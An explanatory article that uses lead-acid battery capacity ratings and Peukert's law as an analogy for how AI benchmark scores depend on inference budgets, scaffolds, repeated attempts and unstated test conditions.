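# Peukert's law and AI benchmarks: rated and delivered capability under different inference budgets

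## Rated capacity and benchmark scores

A battery's capacity is the electric charge it can deliver before it counts as empty. Makers of lead-acid batteries, the rechargeable kind in most cars, state capacity in ampere-hours (Ah). One ampere-hour is the charge that a current of one ampere carries in one hour. A typical "100 Ah" rating means that the battery supplied 5 amperes for 20 hours in its maker's test. At 10 amperes, the same battery lasts about 8.7 hours instead of 10 and delivers about 87 Ah, according to a formula the German scientist Wilhelm Peukert presented in 1897.

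The published scores of AI models also depend on how much computation the model may use on each task. More computation often improves results on hard tasks, but developers and testers usually publish a score for only one amount. Users may give the model much more or much less computation than the testers did.

### Capacity and its test conditions

*A Guide to Understanding Battery Specifications* (MIT Electric Vehicle Team, 2008) defines capacity as the discharge current multiplied by the time the battery takes to go from full charge to the cut-off voltage. A battery's voltage falls as it drains, and the cut-off is the voltage chosen to count as empty, at which the test stops. The educational website Battery University gives a typical cut-off of 1.75 volts per cell for lead-acid batteries, or 10.5 volts for a 12-volt battery, which has six cells.

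The discharge rate is how fast a current empties the battery. Makers often state it in hours. The 20-hour rate, for example, is the steady current that takes a battery from full to its cut-off voltage in 20 hours. Engineers also state it as a multiple of the capacity, called a C-rate. A current of 1C would nominally empty the battery in one hour, so for a 100 Ah battery 1C is 100 amperes, and the 20-hour rate is 0.05C.

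The data sheet for KLB's *WP100-12RNE*, a 12-volt lead-acid battery, lists a capacity of 100 ampere-hours at 5 amperes but only 56.7 at 100 amperes. At 1C, this battery therefore lasts 34 minutes instead of the nominal hour. KLB also sells another 12-volt battery with the same nominal capacity. The two data sheets compare as follows, with the cut-off voltage KLB used for each test in brackets.

| Current | WP100-12RNE | Second "100 Ah" battery |
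|---|---|---|
| 5 A | 100 Ah (10.50 V) | – |
| 9.5 A | 95 Ah (10.50 V) | – |
| 10 A | – | 100 Ah (10.80 V) |
| 17 A | 85 Ah (10.20 V) | 85 Ah (10.20 V) |
| 60 A | – | 60 Ah (9.60 V) |
| 100 A | 56.7 Ah (9.60 V) | 50 Ah (9.60 V) |

At nearly twice its rated current, the WP100-12RNE loses only 5 ampere-hours, compared with 13 in the formula example above. The 87 ampere-hours in that example is therefore only an illustration, since batteries differ in how much capacity they lose in a fast discharge. KLB also lowered the cutoff voltage to 9.60 volts for its test at 100 amperes. If the test had stopped at 10.50 volts, the battery would have delivered even less than 56.7 ampere-hours.

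The second battery is rated at 100 Ah at the 10-hour rate, a harder test than the 20-hour rate. Which of these two "100 Ah" batteries delivers more charge depends on the current. The second delivers more than the WP100-12RNE at around 10 amperes, the same amount at 17 amperes, and less at 100 amperes.

Some makers print several capacities for one product. The *T-105 Data Sheet*, for a 6-volt Trojan battery, lists 185 ampere-hours at the 5-hour rate, 207 at the 10-hour rate, 225 at the 20-hour rate and 250 at the 100-hour rate, all for discharge to 1.75 volts per cell. The highest figure is 35% above the lowest. The data sheet *Solar SSIG 12 95* puts the figure from its slowest discharge, "95Ah @ 100Hr", near the top, and lists 87 ampere-hours at the 20-hour rate and 79 at the 10-hour rate further down. That headline figure is true, but a shopper who overlooks the "@ 100Hr" will overrate this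 battery when comparing it with one rated at 20 hours.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) defines a battery's *rated capacity* as a value that the manufacturer declares and that holds "under specified conditions". Delivered capacity is the charge the battery gives under the load in use, and it matches the rated capacity only when that load resembles the test conditions.

Battery makers do not always state the conditions behind their capacity figures. Diao, Kulkarni and Pecht (2021), in *Development of an Informative Lithium-Ion Battery Datasheet*, found five different capacity terms (rated, minimum, typical, nominal and standard) in the data sheets of 25 lithium-ion batteries from eleven manufacturers, sometimes three of them on one sheet. Only eight of the 25 sheets defined the current that 1C stood for, and discharge rates in multiples of C are hard to check without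 it. Diao and colleagues recommend giving the temperature, charge and discharge rates, and cut-off with every capacity figure.

### Benchmarks, tokens and inference budgets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, consists of software engineering problems, and a program marks each solution by running tests on it. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves.

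Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning tokens count too. Each token takes computation, so the number of tokens roughly measures how much computation a model has used on a task. Running a trained model is called inference, and the inference budget is the amount of tokens, money or time that the model may use on one task.

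Reasoning effort is a setting, such as low or high, that controls how much a model thinks before answering. It is distinct from the inference budget, which can be far larger because it covers a whole attempt at a task, and one attempt can include many calls to the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at high effort settings, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt.

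Those repeated calls come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In one turn the model writes, for example, a command to run, and the scaffold returns the result. People often call the combination of model and scaffold an agent. The scaffold can change the amount of inference even when the model and its effort setting stay the same. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to report any difficulty it meets and then lets it continue. In every comparison on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze, this version used more tokens (weighted by cost) than the plain one. On ARC-AGI-3 the scaffolds that used more tokens also scored higher. That does not prove that the extra tokens caused the higher scores, since an agent that gets further into a task has more left to do and so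 uses more tokens.

Two testers with the same token budget can run quite different tests, depending on how they use it. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes serial from parallel spending. Serial spending puts the whole budget into one long attempt, in which the agent can notice and fix its mistakes. Parallel spending divides the budget among several separate attempts, in the hope that one succeeds.

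Capability can also be reported as a time horizon instead of a percentage score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluation group METR estimates it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

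Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Like a percentage score, a time horizon has its own test conditions. METR stops its runs at a token limit and a time limit, and its staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

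### What a benchmark run holds fixed

McFadyen and colleagues looked up the conditions behind published results on the benchmarks they studied, using 61 sources. These were benchmark papers, developers' announcements and reports about their own models, and prominent leaderboards. The right-hand column shows how many sources did not state each condition at all.

| Condition | Example | Sources that omit it |
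|---|---|---|
| Token cap | 1 million tokens per problem in the research group Epoch AI's later runs of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 69% |
| Turn cap | 50 turns in the SWE-Bench Pro paper | 93% |
| Time limit | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task, on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line work | 77% |
| Submissions per attempt | 1 on TerminalBench's leaderboard | 46% |
| Cost cap | $2 in the SWE-Bench Pro paper | 93% |
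| Separate attempts per task | 5 on TerminalBench's leaderboard | 56% |

The tester must also list the scaffold and its tools (such as a web browser or a place to run code), the reasoning effort, and whether the model gets feedback during the attempt on whether an answer was right. The list must also include the scoring rule, because a test that gives credit for the best of several answers is easier than one that counts only the last.

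A source can leave out some budget limits without being at fault. A run with a firm token cap may not need a turn cap, and some testers may not have set a cost limit. But if a source reports none of these limits, readers can't tell whether the model finished, gave up or ran out of budget.

Even when testers state a limit, its unit makes results hard to compare. Published runs of SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. In their own runs, McFadyen and colleagues found that models had used roughly 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and 16 million by turn 250, so a fivefold range in turns was a more than thirtyfold range in tokens. Under a time limit, the same model could use more tokens on a faster service. METR does not report how long agents take to complete tasks because the time varies so much with the company running the model and the exact set-up.

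*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives a fuller account of its test conditions. Every model worked in the same scaffold, OpenCode, with one GPU of a stated type, eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory. Each run had 10 hours and 5 million tokens, and the agent could check at any time how much of each was left. The agent had internet access and could call more copies of its own model, which drew on the same token budget, but no other model.

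*Agent in a Bottle* counts each token the model writes twice as much as a new token it reads, and each token it rereads from a stored copy one-tenth as much as a new one. McFadyen and colleagues also had a cap of 5 million tokens, for Humanity's Last Exam, but they counted everything the model read and wrote equally. The two caps have the same number but allow different amounts of work, much as KLB's two batteries do.

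### Errors in either direction

A benchmark score measured at one inference budget may mislead readers in the same way that a battery capacity measured at one current misleads a buyer. A large budget corresponds to a slow discharge, because each tends to produce the higher figure.

Whether a published score holds for a user with a different inference budget depends partly on the shape of the score curve, which plots a model's score against its budget. Many curves have a plateau, where more budget adds almost nothing to the score. If the tester's and user's budgets both lie on the plateau, the difference between them hardly matters. If the curve is still steep between the two budgets, the published score will be wrong for that user.

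A benchmark score could be too high or too low for a particular use, as could a battery's rated capacity. The T-105 battery is rated at 225 Ah over 20 hours, but it delivers 185 Ah when emptied in 5 hours and 250 Ah when emptied over 100 hours. Similarly, a company that lets an AI agent work on one problem for days may see more capability than the benchmark measured, while someone who asks a quick question at the lowest effort setting may see less.

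AISI is mostly concerned with tests that allow a model fewer tokens than it would have in real use. A run that hits its token cap counts as a failure, though the model might have succeeded with more tokens, and this affects the longest tasks first.

Test conditions can also be easier than real use. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any of them was right. In half of the runs on their five main benchmarks, the model was also told after each answer whether it was correct. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests, but much less so for a person who does not know the answer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer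 and then replaced it with a worse one. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct solution once they had it.

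## Peukert's law and why fast discharge delivers less

Wilhelm Peukert discharged lead-acid batteries at constant currents and looked for a rule that linked the current to the time each discharge lasted. He published one in 1897 in *Elektrotechnische Zeitschrift*, a German journal of electrical engineering. If you raise the current I to a certain power k and multiply by the discharge time t, the answer comes out about the same whatever the current:

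I^k × t = constant

If k were 1, the left side would be ampere-hours, and the battery would deliver the same charge at any current. For real lead-acid batteries, k is larger than 1, so doubling the current cuts the discharge time by more than half. Peukert fitted the rule to measurements rather than deriving it from the chemistry.

### The formula and a worked example

To use the law, you need one test result to fix the constant. The maker's rating will do. A rated capacity of C ampere-hours over H hours means a rated current of C/H amperes, and the law then becomes:

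t = H × (C / (I × H))^k

Here, t is the time in hours until the battery reaches its cut-off voltage, H is the length of the rated test in hours, C is the rated capacity in ampere-hours, I is the current drawn in amperes, and k is the Peukert exponent, which has no unit.

I^k × t is the same in the rated test and in use, so I^k × t = I_rated^k × H. Dividing by I^k gives t = H × (I_rated / I)^k, and replacing I_rated with C/H gives the formula above.

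Delivered capacity is the current multiplied by the time, or I × H × (I_rated / I)^k. Because H equals C / I_rated, the factor I × H equals C × (I / I_rated), which cancels one power of the bracket:

delivered capacity = C × (I_rated / I)^(k − 1)

A battery with a rated capacity of 100 Ah at the 20-hour rate and an exponent of 1.2 delivers about 87 Ah when discharged at 10 amperes. The bracket in the time formula is 100 / (10 × 20) = 0.5, and 0.5^1.2 is about 0.435. The battery therefore lasts about 20 × 0.435 = 8.7 hours, and 10 amperes for 8.7 hours is 87 Ah. The rated current is 100/20 = 5 amperes, half the actual current, so the shorter formula also gives 100 × 0.5^0.2 ≈ 87 Ah.

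At 100 amperes, the same battery would last 33 minutes and deliver 55 Ah. That is close to the 56.7 Ah KLB lists for its WP100-12RNE at this current, although KLB let the voltage fall further in that test.

Textbooks often write the law as C_p = I^k × t, where C_p is the capacity at a current of one ampere. A University of Colorado lecture, *Lead-acid batteries*, uses this form for the batteries in its teaching laboratory, with k = 1.15 and C_p = 63 Ah. At 2.33 amperes the formula gives 55.5 Ah, close to the manufacturer's rating of 56 Ah.

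This version is easy to misuse, because few makers state a one-ampere capacity and people use the 20-hour figure instead. For the example battery, this gives 100 / 10^1.2 = 6.3 hours at 10 amperes, or 63 Ah instead of 87. The correct C_p is 138 Ah. For this reason, *Discharge Capacity of Energy Storages as a Function of the Discharge Current* (Nebl, Steger and Schweiger, 2017) recommends the version with the rated current.

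### Finding the exponent

Two discharge tests at different currents are enough to calculate k. If the battery lasts t1 hours at current I1 and t2 hours at current I2, then:

k = ln(t2 / t1) / ln(I1 / I2)

The T-105 battery, for which Trojan lists four capacities to the same cut-off voltage, makes a good test case. It delivers 185 Ah in 5 hours, a current of 37 amperes, and 225 Ah in 20 hours, a current of 11.25 amperes. So k = ln(4) / ln(3.29) = 1.16. If Peukert's law held exactly, any other pair of Trojan's figures would give the same answer. Neighbouring pairs give these:

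| Pair of ratings | Currents | k |
|---|---|---|
| 5-hour and 10-hour | 37 A and 20.7 A | 1.19 |
| 10-hour and 20-hour | 20.7 A and 11.25 A | 1.14 |
| 20-hour and 100-hour | 11.25 A and 2.5 A | 1.07 |

The exponent shrinks as the current falls, so a fixed exponent works better between the two tests used to calculate it than far outside them. With k = 1.16, the formula predicts 204 Ah at the current of the 10-hour test, and Trojan lists 207. At 2.5 amperes, well below the currents of the two tests, it predicts 288 Ah, but Trojan lists 250. Nebl and colleagues advise using the equation only to estimate values between two measurements, and the T-105 figures support this advice.

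Typical exponents differ by battery type. Flooded batteries contain free-moving liquid acid. Gel batteries hold the acid in a jelly, and absorbent glass mat (AGM) batteries hold it in a fibre mat between the plates. The two right-hand columns apply the formula to a battery with a rated capacity of 100 Ah.

| Type | Typical k | Delivered at 2 × rated current | Delivered at 20 × rated current |
|---|---|---|---|
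| AGM | 1.05–1.15 | 97–90 Ah | 86–64 Ah |
| Gel | 1.1–1.25 | 93–84 Ah | 74–47 Ah |
| Flooded | 1.2–1.6 | 87–66 Ah | 55–17 Ah |
| Lithium-ion (three cells that Nebl and colleagues tested) | 1.04–1.08 | 97–95 Ah | 89–79 Ah |

The last column is rough because it applies a single exponent across a twentyfold range of current. Lithium-ion cells also vary more than those three suggest. In *Peukert Revisited*, Omar, Van den Bossche and colleagues (2013) calculated exponents from 1.00 to 1.28 for various lithium-ion batteries at room temperature, each from just two discharge rates, 1C and 2C.

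### Why the voltage reaches the cut-off early

A lead-acid cell contains plates of lead and plates of lead dioxide in dilute sulfuric acid. The acid fills the space between the plates and the pores within them. During discharge the acid reacts with both kinds of plate. The reactions drive electrons through the external circuit, but they also coat the plates with lead sulfate, a poor conductor, and weaken the acid.

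The reactions take place on the surfaces of the pores, so they use up the acid there first. New acid has to diffuse in from the space between the plates. Diffusion roughly keeps up with the reactions at a small current, but at a large current it is too slow, and the acid in the pores becomes much weaker than the acid outside.

*Faster Lead-Acid Battery Simulations from Porous-Electrode Theory* (Sulzer, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) models this process mathematically. For the battery modelled, the ratio of the current drawn to the current that diffusion can sustain is 0.6 times the C-rate. At 0.1C, a ten-hour discharge, the ratio is 0.06, and the acid in the model stays almost equally strong throughout the cell. At 2C the ratio is 1.2, and the acid's strength differs greatly between parts of the cell.

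Weak acid in the pores lowers the voltage because each reaction's voltage depends on the acid concentration where it happens. *Lead-acid batteries* gives an idealised equation in which this dependence is logarithmic. Halving the concentration lowers the voltage by about 18 millivolts, and cutting the concentration to a hundredth lowers it by about 120. The voltage therefore falls slowly at first, then steeply once the acid in the pores is nearly gone.

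Electrical resistance also lowers the voltage as soon as current flows. With an internal resistance of 0.01 ohms, a current of 100 amperes lowers the voltage by 1 volt. This part of the drop does not mean the battery is running out, which may be why KLB allows a lower cut-off voltage in its fast tests.

Together these losses lower the voltage to the cut-off, which ends the test. Usable acid remains between the plates, and much of the lead and lead dioxide has not reacted.

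In the model of Sulzer and colleagues, what ends a discharge depends on the current. Below about 1C, the discharge ends when the battery's acid is used up. Above that, it ends when the voltage falls to 10.5 volts, while acid remains. Peukert's law would give a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales for current and capacity, but the modelled line bends because of these two different limits. The model agreed well with measurements from a real 17 Ah battery, but the researchers compared them only at currents from 0.5 to 3 amperes, which is below 0.2C for that battery. The high-current results therefore come only from the model.

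Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from diffusion. Omar and colleagues report that Cugnet, Dubarry and Liaw simulated a lead-acid battery in 2010 and attributed most of the effect to lead sulfate, which clogs the pores and reduces the surface available for the reaction. Galushkin et al. (2020), in *Analysis of Generalized Peukert's Equations for Capacity Calculation of Lithium-Ion Cells*, object that alkaline and lithium-ion batteries form no lead sulfate yet follow Peukert's law over part of their range. This is a good argument against sulfate as the general cause, but a weaker one against sulfate as a cause in lead-acid batteries, since different mechanisms can produce similarly shaped curves.

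Cree, Wilson and Scott (2026) take a more general approach in *Derivation and experimental analysis of Peukert's equation*, representing a battery as a resistor in series with a "fractional capacitor", a component whose voltage depends on the whole history of the current through it. Unlike an ordinary capacitor, which returns all the charge it received, a fractional capacitor returns less in the same cycle.

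If the resistance is negligible and the charging and discharging currents are equal, Peukert's law follows exactly from the model, and k is 1 divided by a number that describes how close the component is to an ordinary capacitor. For six of the ten batteries tested, the values that fitted the discharge times also predicted the response to small alternating currents reasonably well. For the other four, all lithium iron phosphate or lithium titanate, they did not. All ten were lithium-ion or sodium-ion batteries, so the model has not yet been tested on lead-acid batteries, the kind Peukert measured.

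### Most of the missing charge is still in the battery

A battery that reaches its cut-off voltage during a fast discharge is "empty" only in the sense that it can't keep supplying that current without its voltage falling too low. The fast discharge doesn't destroy the missing ampere-hours or turn them into heat, though people often think it does.

When the load stops, acid continues to diffuse into the pores, and the voltage rises again. After a rest of several hours or a day, the battery can deliver much of the remaining charge. It can also deliver this charge without a rest if the user reduces the current, because a smaller current uses less acid per second and loses less voltage to resistance.

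In the example above, the battery delivers 55 Ah at 100 amperes before the discharge ends. Up to 45 Ah of the rated charge remains, enough for as much as nine hours at 5 amperes. Because this charge remains, the battery also needs less to refill. *Lead-acid batteries* reports that a battery typically returns 90% of the charge put in, so refilling would take about 61 Ah after the fast discharge, compared with 111 Ah after a full 100 Ah discharge.

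Some energy turns into heat. Energy is charge multiplied by voltage, and a large current delivers each ampere-hour at a lower voltage. A fast discharge therefore delivers less energy, both because the battery stops earlier and because each ampere-hour does less work. Only the charge left behind by the early stop becomes available again after a rest.

Omar and colleagues measured recovery in a 2.3 Ah lithium iron phosphate cell. They discharged it at various currents to its minimum voltage, let it rest, and then discharged it again at 0.5C. The voltage rose more after faster discharges, and the cell delivered additional charge. The amount of additional charge also depended on whether the cell had rested for 15 or 40 minutes.

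A battery can deliver less usable energy in bursts than in a steady discharge at the same average current. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found this in 2016 for alkaline, nickel-metal hydride and lithium-ion batteries. The bursts need a larger current to reach the same average, and the extra voltage loss during them outweighed anything the battery recovered during the pauses. A pause helps if the current before and after it stays the same, but it can hurt if the current has to rise to make up for it.

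### Where the law fails

Peukert's formula contains one current and one exponent. It has no term for temperature, age, or anything that happened earlier in the discharge.

*A critical review of using the Peukert equation* (Doerffel and Sharkh, 2006) focuses on this and covers both lead-acid and lithium-ion batteries. As Nebl and colleagues summarise it, the equation can't accurately predict the remaining charge unless the current and temperature stay constant. The plain formula therefore can't serve as a fuel gauge for an electric car, whose current changes whenever the driver moves the pedal. It doesn't account for the charge that becomes available again when gentle driving follows hard acceleration.

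The law can still be useful as part of a larger model. Hausmann and Depcik divided a discharge into one-second steps and adjusted each step for current and temperature, using a version of Peukert's equation for the current. *A Critical Study of Using the Peukert Equation and Its Generalizations* (Galushkin, Yazvinskaya and Galushkin, 2020) reports that the error for automotive lithium batteries under changing loads was at most 5%.

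#### Temperature and age

Omar and colleagues discharged four kinds of lithium-ion cell at −18, 0, 25 and 40 °C, at rates from about 0.3C to 10C. At the same 1C current, a nickel manganese cobalt cell delivered only 57% as much charge at −18 °C as at 25 °C. Peukert's formula has no term for temperature, so it would predict no difference.

For the lithium iron phosphate cell, the exponent stayed close to 1 between 0 and 40 °C. At −18 °C it reached 1.85, but it was below 1 for currents between 0.33C and 2C, so the cell delivered more charge when discharged faster within that range. Discharge can warm a cold cell. In a test at 0 °C and 10C, the same cell's voltage fell almost to the cut-off, then recovered as the cell heated to 43 °C, and the cell delivered nearly as much charge as in a slow discharge.

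Heat can also end a test early. In a 40 °C chamber, the nickel manganese cobalt cell reached its 50 °C safety limit during fast discharges, so it delivered less than it did at 25 °C.

The exponent also changes as a battery ages. Omar and colleagues found that it rose as they repeatedly charged and discharged a lithium iron phosphate cell at 40 °C. Using a new battery's exponent will therefore overestimate an old battery's capacity at high current, even after adjusting for its lost rated capacity.

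#### Very small currents

The capacity predicted by the formula rises without limit as the current falls. At 0.005 amperes, a thousandth of the rated current, it predicts that the 100 Ah battery in the example would deliver 398 Ah over nine years. A real lead-acid battery would be flat long before then, because side reactions slowly discharge it even when nothing is connected.

Many researchers have concluded that the law must break down at small currents, but Cree and colleagues argue that the usual experiment can't show where this happens. Testers normally charge the battery at the same current every time and vary only the discharge current. A battery can't return more charge than it received, so its capacity has to level off as the discharge current falls.

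Cree and colleagues instead charged each battery at the same current they used to discharge it. They tested most of the ten batteries down to C/256, a rate at which a single discharge takes more than ten days, and saw no clear departure from the law.

The effect was tiny, though. The exponents they found at the lowest currents were about 1.01 to 1.02, and with k = 1.01, an eightfold cut in current adds only about 2% to capacity. They also expect the law to fail at some still smaller current. For someone using a lead-acid battery, the T-105's falling exponent is the better guide, and it means that further cuts in current add less and less capacity.

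#### Very large currents

At the other end, the law overestimates capacity. Nebl and colleagues discharged three lithium-ion cells and four capacitors at 25 °C, with metal heat sinks to limit warming. They tested each device at ten or more currents, in random order so that ageing would not distort the trend, and ran each measurement three times.

At low and medium currents the results lay on the straight line that Peukert's law predicts. At high currents they fell below it, a drop the researchers call the "Peukert bend". In the fitted curves, delivered charge was about 30% below the law's prediction at 15 amperes for a 4.5 Ah cell, 29.5 amperes for a 1.1 Ah cell and 307 amperes for a 20 Ah cell. These currents are close to the makers' limits for continuous current, which are 13, 30 and 300 amperes, so the law worked well over most of the permitted range and failed around its upper end.

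Internal resistance is the simplest explanation. If the current is large enough, the voltage falls to the cut-off as soon as the discharge begins and the battery delivers nothing, but Peukert's formula predicts some capacity at every current. Cree and colleagues caution that resistance may not be the only cause, because some published results seem to follow two different power laws before resistance dominates.

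Galushkin and colleagues pushed five lithium-ion cells further, from 0.2C up to currents at which they delivered only about a tenth of their nominal capacity. Peukert's equation fitted in two ranges. At low currents, k was between 1.007 and 1.015, and the error was below 1%. At the highest currents, k was between 5.0 and 6.8, with errors of up to 7.2%. No single exponent worked between these ranges, because capacity went from almost constant to falling steeply as the current rose.

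To cover the whole range, they tested several generalised equations. One of the simpler ones is:

delivered capacity = C_max / (1 + (I / I_half)^n)

C_max is the capacity at very small currents, I_half is the current at which the cell delivers half of that, and n controls how sharply capacity falls as current rises. For a 2.8 Ah cell, the best fit gave an I_half of about 32 amperes and an n of 5.5. On that curve, the cell delivers 98% of its maximum capacity at 15 amperes and 50% at 32.

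This equation fitted the five cells with errors of 1.6% to 2.6%, and another, based on the bell curve, had errors of 0.5% to 1.9%. The same researchers had earlier tried these equations on eleven lithium-ion cells, with similar results. Each equation has three adjustable numbers that were set using the same data, so these errors don't show how well it would predict a new cell. The current at which capacity halved ranged from about 5 to 22 times the 1C current across the eleven cells, so a buyer would still need measurements of the particular model.

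### Several ratings for several uses

Makers mostly deal with this by testing batteries the way people will use them. Trojan's list of four capacities is one example. A buyer who plans to empty the battery in 10 hours can read the 10-hour figure and does not need Peukert's formula.

Car batteries need a different kind of test. Starting an engine may take 500 amperes, according to *Lead-acid batteries*, but only for a few seconds, and then the car's generator recharges the battery. A 20-hour capacity says little about whether the engine will start on a winter morning. Many car batteries therefore carry two other ratings:

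- **Cold cranking amps** are the current that a fully charged 12-volt battery can supply for 30 seconds at −18 °C while its voltage stays at 7.2 volts or more.
- **Reserve capacity** is the number of minutes for which the battery can supply 25 amperes at about 27 °C before it falls to 10.5 volts. It gives an idea of how long a car could keep running after its generator failed.

Peukert's law can roughly relate reserve capacity to the 20-hour figure. For the 100 Ah battery with k = 1.2, it predicts 72 Ah at 25 amperes, or a reserve capacity of about 174 minutes.

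Peukert's law does not help predict cold cranking amps. Thirty seconds at 500 amperes uses only 4.2 Ah, a small part of the battery's charge, so the test measures how far the voltage drops in the cold. That drop can differ widely between two batteries with the same 20-hour capacity.

Plate design is one reason fast discharge delivers less. Batteries for deep discharge have thicker plates, which are more rugged but give the acid further to travel. Starter batteries can supply a short burst of high current but wear out quickly if drained deeply. *Lead-acid batteries* reports that starter batteries typically last 500 cycles when each cycle uses only 20% of the charge.

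The length of the capacity test also varies with the product. For lithium-ion cells designed to store a lot of energy, the rated current would usually empty the cell in three hours. The deep-discharge batteries in the Colorado laboratory have a 24-hour rating of 56 Ah, but each would deliver only about 36 Ah if emptied in an hour.

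## How extra inference budget changes a model's score

A lead-acid battery delivers less charge at a high current because acid can't diffuse into the plates fast enough. A model with a small inference budget scores lower for different reasons. It may have to answer before it has finished working through the problem, or it may get only one try at a task it would solve on the tenth. How much a larger budget helps depends on how the model uses it, and often on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

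### Serial and parallel spending

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several uses for a larger budget: more samples, reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of checking and tool calls. Longer reasoning and more tool calls within one attempt use the budget serially, while separate attempts use it in parallel.

Longer reasoning helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs twenty calculations in a row, a model that answers at once has to do them all in the computation for a few tokens. A model that writes out its working can do them one at a time and read back the earlier results.

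Even a little reasoning can improve a model's accuracy substantially. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was 20.6 percentage points more accurate at low effort than with reasoning switched off, on problems about what is in front of or behind what. In a separate test with much longer problems, the model at high effort got 94% right in their original form but only 65% in an equivalent form, even though it had not run out of tokens.

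Tools can let an agent find and fix mistakes as it works. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. If it learns only at the end whether everything worked, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, or about 10,000 steps. If it can test each step and redo the ones that fail, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 steps in total. Real tasks are messier, but this is why running the code after each change can be far more efficient than starting over.

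Parallel attempts have advantages too. They can run at the same time, so the user waits less, and they can need less computation per token. In the usual language model design, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the attempt's length, as Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Let Me Think!* (2025). That part of the computation is about ten times as large for one attempt of 10,000 tokens as for ten attempts of 1,000 tokens.

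Testers can measure a serial score curve by scoring one long run at several points, or by doing separate runs with different budgets. METR warns that the two methods agree only if the agent does not plan around its budget. Someone with a week to do a job may start it differently from someone with a day.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Parallel spending is the easier kind to analyse. If a model solves a task with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

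1 − (1 − p)^n

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02 and 50 attempts, that is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one success. Another 50 attempts raise the chance to 87%, and 50 more to 95%.

The curve for a single task therefore climbs while n is around 1/p and soon flattens. A benchmark can behave differently because its tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks in four equal groups, with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The table shows how many tasks in each group a model would solve on average.

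| Attempts per task | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 3 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 19 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 68 |

With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves nearly all of one group of tasks and a good share of the next. The total therefore rises by 16 to 25 tasks each time, although the chance of solving any single task does not rise that steadily. At 10,000 attempts the model would solve about 91 tasks, and the curve would then flatten because this benchmark has no harder group left.

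Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in real data. They looked at early open models called Pythia on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, roughly according to a power law:

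−log(average success rate) ≈ a × n^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this law appears when the benchmark has enough tasks with a very small p, distributed in a particular way. The slow, steady rise therefore depends partly on the benchmark, and the same model could show a different curve on a different mix of tasks.

The formula therefore also needs each problem's own success rate rather than the average across problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had p = 0.27, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

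### Picking out the right answer

The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt is right. Researchers call the share of such tasks *coverage*. High coverage is useful only if the user can recognise the right answer among, say, 1,000 different ones, for example with a program that checks proofs or a good set of tests for software.

The best-known early study of repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

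Running a weak model several times could also be cheaper than running a strong one once. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

The same software tests were used to select the answers and to grade them, so the 56% measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 250 candidates worked. A programmer without those tests would have had to find the working solution among the candidates.

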